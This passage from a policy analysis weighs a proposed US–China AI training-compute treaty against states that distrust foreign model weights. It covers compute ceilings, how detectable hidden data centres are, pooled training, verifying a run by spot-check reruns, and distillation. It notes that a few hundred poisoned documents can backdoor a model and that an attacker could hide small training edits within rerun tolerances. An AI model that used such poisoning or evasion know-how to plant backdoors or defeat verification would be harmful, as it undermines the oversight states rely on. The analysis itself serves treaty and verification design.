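For the state in the last row, the formula gives −30 at d = 0, but the true cost is zero because the state would have used the public model with or without a treaty.

The objection is therefore right about the leaders, but distrust does not make a training limit more burdensome for every other state. A state that never planned to train a large model loses nothing, however much it distrusts foreign weights. The burden falls on states that distrust foreign weights and would otherwise train well above the limit, such as South Korea with its frontier project and perhaps India and France. France is an intermediate case because it would still have Mistral's existing models. The *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* by the Centre for Future Generations,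 a European think tank, puts Mistral 6 to 12 months behind the leading American and Chinese models.

A limit would also affect the United States and China differently. The Chinese models available so far trail the best American ones, and a freeze would make that gap permanent unless China could close it with better methods, which the treaty would also restrict. Scher's team concedes that the United States would give up its technological lead over time. Neither government automatically controls its companies' weights, as the Pentagon discovered with Anthropic.

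Scher's team argues that a treaty between the United States and China would also need other ambitious states. Without global enforcement, they write, an American and Chinese halt would last only until the next closest country caught up, probably in a couple of years. They hope to attract other states with security and access to AI infrastructure, and would sanction those that refuse. Shared infrastructure is a weak incentive for a state whose main fear is dependence on Washington or Beijing.

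Keeping old weights legal also favours anyone who trains early. A government that expects a limit in two years can protect itself most cheaply by doing a large domestic training run now. Announcing a limit could therefore set off the training it is meant to prevent, and states that distrust foreign weights would have the strongest reason to hurry.

### Exempting smaller runs

The simplest remedy is a higher ceiling, or a separate allowance for national models. A ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would permit every model in the first table. A higher ceiling would also be easier to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten find that outsiders can usually spot a data centre with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws around 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers or chillers. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hotel's or a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

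The A.X K1 team assumed that each of its chips would sustain 3.84 × 10^14 operations per second. At that speed, a hidden site would need the following time to break each ceiling:

| Chips | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 30 days | 10 months |

A site too small to find could exceed the lowest ceiling in a month. Exceeding 10^25 in a month would take a site that satellites can usually see, though Koopmanschap and Barten warn that a state that deliberately hid its chips might conceal 10,000 or more. Undetected cheating matters to distrustful states too, because a rival that cheated would soon have a better model than any public one.

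A higher ceiling would become more dangerous over time. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling to a third each year, a 10^25 run three years from now would match one of about 2.7 × 10^26 today, more than ten times the largest Chinese run so far. The treaty's leaders would then have to lower the ceiling, which would constrain national models again, or restrict research. Dozens of states could also use an allowance for national models, and inspectors would have to monitor all of them.

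### Training together

Allies could share the cost of one good model. Europe already has joint projects, including OpenEuroLLM and the recently announced Frontier AI Initiative. The Centre for Future Generations argues that Europe would struggle whether its countries worked alone or together, because it hosts 5 to 6 percent of the world's AI computing, against about 75 percent in the United States, and has fewer than two qualified candidates for every three vacancies for advanced AI engineers.

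A treaty's ceiling applies to each training run, whoever pays for it, so ten allies pooling their resources would not be allowed to train a larger model than one of them could alone. They would gain better data, more engineers and a model that each of them had watched being made, but at 10^24 FLOP the model would still use less training computation than Apertus did.

Joint training helps much more if the treaty allows members one shared run above the ceiling in exchange for none of their own. Inspectors can watch one large run more easily than ten medium ones. The members would have to agree on who holds the weights, and each would need a full copy to be safe from the others. The Stanford memo describes serious collective action problems in any alliance of middle powers that wants its own AI supply, and adds that Washington might treat the alliance as a threat and offer its members separate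 deals.

### Making training reproducible

Publishing how a model was trained may also lower d. The developers of Apertus released the training code, data preparation scripts, and intermediate checkpoints along with the final weights, so someone who doubts the model can in principle repeat the training and compare the results.

A full repeat would take 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, so a 10^24 ceiling would ban the check as well as the original run. But a checker can repeat small pieces of the run instead. The team saved a copy of the model every 250 steps. If each step used the 16.8 million tokens of its scaling tests, one stretch between copies covers 4.2 billion tokens, and the whole run contains about 3,600 stretches. A checker would load one saved copy, train it on the declared data for 250 steps and compare the result with the next copy to see whether they are close. At the speed the team measured,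 repeating one stretch takes around 1,600 chip-hours, or about $5,000 at $3 per chip-hour. It uses about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below even the draft treaty's threshold for monitoring. Checking 36 randomly chosen stretches, 1 percent of the run, would cost less than $200,000.

The checker needs every copy of the model saved during training, but these take a lot of storage and developers rarely publish them. Chips also add numbers in slightly different orders on each run, so the results don't match exactly. The checker has to allow some difference, and a careful attacker could try to hide a small edit within it. If the attacker tampered with a single stretch of training, checking 1 percent of the run would probably miss it.

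Even a perfect repeat of the training run proves only that the developer trained on the data it declared, not that the data are harmless. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison a model. Still, a ministry can search text far more easily than weights. The Apertus team added synthetic text to its pretraining data for research on poisoning and memorisation, and published that text for anyone to inspect. With most open-weight models, a ministry could not find out about such an addition.

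### Published data and public models as raw material

Published data also make domestic pretraining cheaper. The Korean model Motif 3 trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens, about 70 percent of them from text collections that Nvidia publishes, according to *Motif 3* (2026). SK Telecom likewise took most of its English web text from published collections, chiefly Nvidia's. Its classifiers scored each document for educational value and difficulty, so they would not catch a poisoned document that was well written and hard.

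These teams still depend on a foreign supplier, but Nvidia cannot withdraw a collection that they have already copied.

A state can also use public weights to generate training text for its own model. SK Telecom generated some of A.X K2's data with what it calls stronger open-source models, which its description of the corpus does not name. This turns some of V(public) into V(home). A ministry that would never run Qwen on a secret network might use it to generate a billion tokens of solved programming problems, check that the programs work, and train a domestic model on them. If the domestic model started from random weights, the main remaining risks would be visible slant and flawed code. A treaty that counts only training computation would not count the work of generating the text.

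Distillation from public weights is probably the most useful remedy under a strict training limit, because a state can do it without asking anyone. It cannot close the whole gap, since a smaller model can learn only so much from a larger one, and the licences on the public weights may forbid it.

### Inspection and promises of access

Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors, four include cryptographic proofs of what a developer trained, and three include reruns of declared work. These measures are meant to show that nobody trained too much, but with small changes they could also reassure a state that a model is clean. Inspectors who already watch the chips could record a digital fingerprint of every data file and every saved copy of the model, and any government could later check a published model against that record.

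Witnessed training would come too late for Kimi K3, Gemma and gpt-oss, the models a state would fall back on under a limit, because nobody witnessed their training in this way. After a 10^24 ban, nobody could train a replacement of the same size under inspection. Witnessed training would certify only smaller models, which many states could make for themselves.

Governments could instead promise other states access to models. The Stanford memo discusses a bargain in which the United States guarantees access to frontier models in return for safety commitments. According to the memo, other governments would probably not believe the guarantee, since many do not see Washington as a reliable long-term partner, and the bargain would probably work mainly for countries with something to offer, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. A promise of hosted access would also not address a state's fear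 of backdoors or slant.

A shared run above the ceiling, with every member's engineers present and all the data open to them, would address more of these fears than any other arrangement. Using invented values again, suppose the resulting model were worth 85 and members discounted it by only 10 percent. It would be worth 76.5 to each of them, and the ambitious state's loss at d = 0.5 would drop from 40 to 23.5. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored development project, but as one of the conditions for lifting the restrictions, perhaps decades later, whereas a state that distrusts foreign weights would need it on the day it signs.
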